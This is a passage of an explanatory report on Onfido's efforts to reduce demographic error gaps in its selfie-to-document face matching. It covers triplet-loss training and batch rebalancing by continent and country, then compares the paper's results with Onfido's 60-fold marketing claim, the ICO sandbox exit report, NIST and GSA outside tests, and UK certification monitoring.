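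A single score has to favour one view or the other. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, an early proposal, uses the largest differences between groups, so it would barely reflect Onfido's main finding. Like the ratio of 63, it also leaves out every group between the best and the worst. In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime reports comparing 19 fairness metrics and finding that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, drew the stronger conclusion from the same research that no single metric is reliable.

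A better version of Onfido's test would therefore report both error rates for every group, with confidence intervals that allow for the repeated use of each face. It would count failed captures and check the country labels against a smaller sample of volunteers who stated their own ethnicity. It would also need more people to measure access, because at an FRR of 0.6%, 1,000 people produce about six rejections, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.3%. Onfido would have needed about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate was double another's.

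## Retraining the model and testing it again

### What the model learns from each batch

Onfido's researchers narrowed the gap between continents without adding any images. They changed how often the training software drew pairs from each group.

The software learned from sets of three images, called triplets. One is the anchor, such as a customer's selfie. The positive is the same customer's document photograph, and the negative is a stranger's document photograph. Training should leave the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative, by a set margin. Bruveris and colleagues measured how far a triplet falls short of this with a formula called triplet loss:

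$$L = \max(D_{ap} - D_{an} + \alpha,\ 0)$$

Here $D_{ap}$ and $D_{an}$ are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, and $\alpha$ is the margin, which the researchers set at 0.6. Suppose the squared distance from a selfie to its own document is 0.5 and to a stranger's document is 0.9. The loss is 0.2, so the software adjusts the model to reduce the first distance and increase the second. If the squared distance to the stranger's document were 1.3, the loss would be zero and the triplet would not change the model.

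Most strangers are therefore useless for training, so the researchers drew batches of 10,240 pairs, looked for the strangers who were still too close to each customer, and picked one at random. They did this twice for every pair, once with the selfie as the anchor and once with the document, which gave 20,480 triplets per batch.

The mix of people in the batch matters because the model can already tell most Nigerians from most Poles, so it learns to distinguish Nigerian faces mainly by comparing them with other Africans. At Africa's original share of 0.5%, a batch has only about 51 African pairs. The software can therefore compare each African selfie with about 50 African strangers, but each European selfie with more than 6,000 European strangers, who are likely to include some close lookalikes.

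### Ways of filling a batch

The simplest remedy was to draw equally from all six continent groups (counting "unknown" as one). The researchers also tried fixed weights of 3 for Africa and Asia and 1 for each of the other four groups. These weights add up to 10, so Africa gets three tenths of each batch. The expected number of pairs in a batch of 10,240 is:

| Group | Original mix | Equal sampling | Fixed weights |
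|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,246 | 1,707 | 1,024 |
| America | 1,546 | 1,707 | 1,024 |
| Asia | 481 | 1,707 | 3,072 |
| Africa | 51 | 1,707 | 3,072 |
| Oceania | 31 | 1,707 | 1,024 |
| Unknown | 1,874 | 1,707 | 1,024 |

With fixed weights, each African selfie can be compared with about 60 times as many African strangers as in the original mix, but the average African pair comes up 366 times as often as the average European one. Onfido had only about 34,000 African pairs, so it takes only 11 batches to make as many African draws as there are pairs, compared with about 4,000 batches for Europe's 4.1 million pairs. This repetition risks overfitting, where the model gets better at telling those particular people apart but not other Africans.

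The researchers admitted that the choice of 3 and 1 was open to criticism as ad hoc. Their alternative, dynamic sampling, sets the weights from the model's errors as training goes on. The software periodically measures each group's FAR on a separate validation set, using a threshold that gives an overall FAR of 1 in 100,000. It then calculates a target weight for group $i$:

$$\tilde{w}_i = FAR_i^{\lambda}, \quad \lambda = \log_{10} 4 \approx 0.6$$

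A group with ten times the FAR of another gets four times the weight. Africa's FAR was initially 63 times Europe's, which would give it about 12 times the weight. A ratio of 2.5 would give it 1.7 times the weight. To avoid sudden jumps, the software moves each weight only a fifth of the way towards its target at each update. If Africa's FAR falls and another group's becomes the highest, the extra weight gradually shifts to that group.

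Finally, the researchers tried batches of 2,048 pairs from a single continent, because they expected a batch of similar people to contain more strangers who were hard to tell apart.

All these methods need group labels on the training images as well as the test images, and paragraph 8 covers the use of labels in training less clearly than their use in testing.

### The gap after retraining

Rebalancing by continent cut the African FAR from 63 times the European rate to 2.5 times. Equal, fixed and dynamic sampling gave similar results, with fixed weights slightly ahead of equal ones. Bruveris and colleagues suggested that fixed weights did better because images from Europe, America and Oceania look alike, so giving each of these continents an equal share would leave Africa and Asia underrepresented.

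After dynamic sampling, the previously tight cluster of African faces in the model's map was also more spread out and better connected to the rest. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to tell African faces apart.

Chance cannot explain the improvement. If the European rate stayed at about 16 false acceptances per million, a ratio of 2.5 implies about 40 per million for Africa. If the errors were independent, the 95% range for the new ratio would be about 1.4 to 4.5, far below the range of 38 to 110 for the old one. The rebalanced models also had more training than the original model, and the researchers reported no control model with the same extra training on the original mix. But training on that mix had widened the gap, so more of the same training is unlikely to have closed it.

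Single-group batches failed. The FAR for each continent swung widely during training, and when Africa's improved, Asia's tended to get worse, and vice versa. The researchers thought the model was getting better on the group it had just seen while forgetting the others, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Rebalancing by continent still left large gaps between countries. The FAR of about 500 per million within China came from a model already rebalanced this way. At that rate, a random person from China would pass the face comparison with a Chinese stranger's document about once in 2,000 attempts.

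The researchers therefore tried weights by country, giving each country in Africa, Asia and Latin America a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 1. A batch would then contain about 546 Nigerian pairs and 137 French ones. This worked better than sampling by continent for most countries. Dynamic weights by country did worse than these fixed ones. The researchers said the reasons were not entirely clear, but they suspected overfitting, since some countries had few images to repeat.

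### What rebalancing cost, and what it left

At the same overall FAR, the model with fixed country weights had a slightly higher FRR than the model before rebalancing. Bruveris and colleagues considered the increase small compared with the gain, and showed it only as a curve on a graph. Small increases still matter to a company that checks millions of people, because a rise from 0.6% to 0.7%, for example, would turn away another 1,000 honest customers in every million.

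Retraining also widened the relative gap between women and men. The FAR fell for both, but proportionally more for men, whose rate was already about half that of women. The researchers suggested that the training data might be responsible, because men outnumbered women by almost two to one among the images with a known gender. They had balanced the batches by place but not by gender.

Rebalancing may remove bias or only reduce it, depending partly on where the bias comes from. Bruveris and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues in which a balanced training set significantly improved accuracy on non-white faces. They also describe a test by Albiero and colleagues on Chilean identity cards. The worst model in that test was the only one its developers had trained specifically to match selfies with documents. Its training images were mostly of Asian people, which Albiero and colleagues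 thought might explain its poor performance.

But Onfido's results show that training on equal numbers of pairs from each group does not guarantee equal error rates. With fixed weights, the model was trained on three times as many African pairs as European ones, and the African FAR was still well above the European one. One likely reason is that drawing the same 34,000 pairs repeatedly adds no new faces. Rebalancing also cannot correct for poor cameras or documents that obscure the face. Including more African customers in the dataset would probably add variety, but collecting their photographs would raise the legal questions again.

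### Did Onfido complete the plan?

The sandbox plan called for a second test on a different labelled dataset. Bruveris and colleagues describe only one evaluation dataset, which they used to compare the models before and after rebalancing. It was separate from the training images, so the improvement did not come only from the model memorising faces. They also report averaging the overall error curves over five different splits of the images into validation and test sets, with stable results.

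This test is weaker than one on a fresh dataset, because the researchers compared several strategies on the same collection and the one that scored best may owe part of its lead to luck. Luck could easily affect the small differences between equal, fixed and dynamic sampling, but it could not produce a 25-fold reduction. Testing on newly collected data would also have shown whether the improvement lasted as Onfido's customers, their phones and their documents changed.

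The ICO doesn't mention a second dataset in the exit report either. It lists measuring "the performance changes" among the work done and refers readers to the paper for details. Onfido may have run another test between the paper's publication in February 2020 and the end of the project in August, but neither document includes results from one.

There is even less about monitoring. The ICO wrote in the exit report that the research was iterative and would continue, and that Onfido would use a mixture of the paper's methods when it retrained its models. It did not describe how often Onfido would test the software, which groups it would compare or how large a gap would require action, so an outsider could not use these stated intentions to check whether the monitoring happened.

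The ICO reported no test of its own. In the body of the exit report, it writes that Onfido "has indicated" that the results appear successful. In the executive summary, it leaves out the attribution and writes that the results "appear successful", so someone who read only the summary could take this for the ICO's own finding.

### The 60-fold claim

In August 2020, Onfido reported larger improvements, tenfold overall and 60-fold in false acceptance for faces of African descent, according to Biometric Update's *Onfido working to eliminate demographic differences in biometric facial recognition technology*. Susana Lopes, Onfido's director of product, told Axios that the company had changed its training method to help the software learn from an unbalanced dataset.

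The 60-fold claim and the research paper's 63 measure different things. The 63 is a gap between two groups at one time, which shrank by a factor of 25. The 60-fold claim compares one group's error rate before and after a change. If a company cut both its African and European FARs 60-fold, the gap between them would stay the same. If the African rate fell 60-fold while everyone else's fell tenfold, the gap would shrink only sixfold.

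The claim also does not follow from the paper's results. If the European rate stayed about the same, the African rate fell about 25-fold, from 1,000 per million to 40. Onfido may have been describing a later model or comparing it with an older one, but Biometric Update's article identifies neither. The article also refers to people "of African descent", whereas the researchers counted African documents.

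The overall figures are just as hard to reconcile. Onfido claimed an FAR of 0.01% at an FRR of 1%, described in the article as the highest accuracy ever reported for this task. The fine-tuned model in Onfido's paper had an FRR of 0.6% at an FAR of 0.001%, both lower. The August test images may have been harder. Because the test is not described, the 60-fold figure is a marketing claim that adds little to the paper's evidence.

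### What outside testers have found

NIST has independently tested software that Entrust submitted under the Onfido name, but the test measured how well it estimates people's ages, so it does not show how well the company's software matches faces. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported false negative rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, which were the lowest and second-lowest in that test so far.

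In tests of other companies' face matchers, NIST found in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by factors below 3. False positive rates were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. Onfido's original ratio of 63 was also between false positive rates, so it was unexceptional for its time.

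Singal reported that such gaps were still present in NIST's September 2026 one-to-one results. For each algorithm, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the lowest and highest rates of failing to match two images of the same person, among people born in different regions. A bank could use these rates to compare suppliers, but NIST tests on images such as visa and border photographs, which are unlike a phone snapshot of a driving licence.

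*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to Onfido's actual service. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people who used their own phones to try five commercial identity checks. The researchers gave the products code names, so the results don't show whether Onfido's was among them. They counted every rejection of a genuine person, whether the cause was a blurred picture, the document check or the face comparison.

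The best product, "Marmot", rejected 10.5% of genuine attempts, and the worst, "Hedgehog", rejected 53.1%. "Dingo" rejected 15.8% overall but more than 21.3% for Black participants and for those with the darkest skin, a bigger difference than chance would explain. "Wombat" rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. These rates are far above Onfido's false rejection rate of 0.6%, mainly because they cover the whole process, and they suggest that face matching may cause only a small part of the rejections of honest people.

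In this study, however, "equitable" means only that no group's rejection rate was outside the range that chance could explain. For "Badger", that range ran from 6.4% to 22.2%, so the product could have rejected one group more than three times as often as another and still been called equitable. The study also excluded people who gave up before trying all five products, and it did not report false acceptances.

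British identity providers often lack even their own figures on accuracy for different demographic groups. In 2024, certified services assessed bias inconsistently, according to *Using data to improve inclusion in certified digital identity services* (2025), a government blog post. The government responded with more specific testing requirements in version 0.4 of its trust framework, the rules for certified services. In 2025, 41% of surveyed services with biometric technology recorded its accuracy by demographic group, up from 30%, according to *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025*. In October 2026, the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes was still finding gaps in demographic testing, according to McConvey's *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (2026).

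The regulator cannot count on being told when someone finds bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned only the week before of historical bias in software that police across the UK used to search the Police National Database. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

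The Home Office's software, made by Cognitec, dated from 2020, the year of Onfido's paper. Cognitec had since updated it several times, and NIST had recorded improvements, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The people in the police searches did not benefit, because the Home Office was still using the old version. The software searches a database for possible matches, so its error rates are of little use for judging selfie checks.
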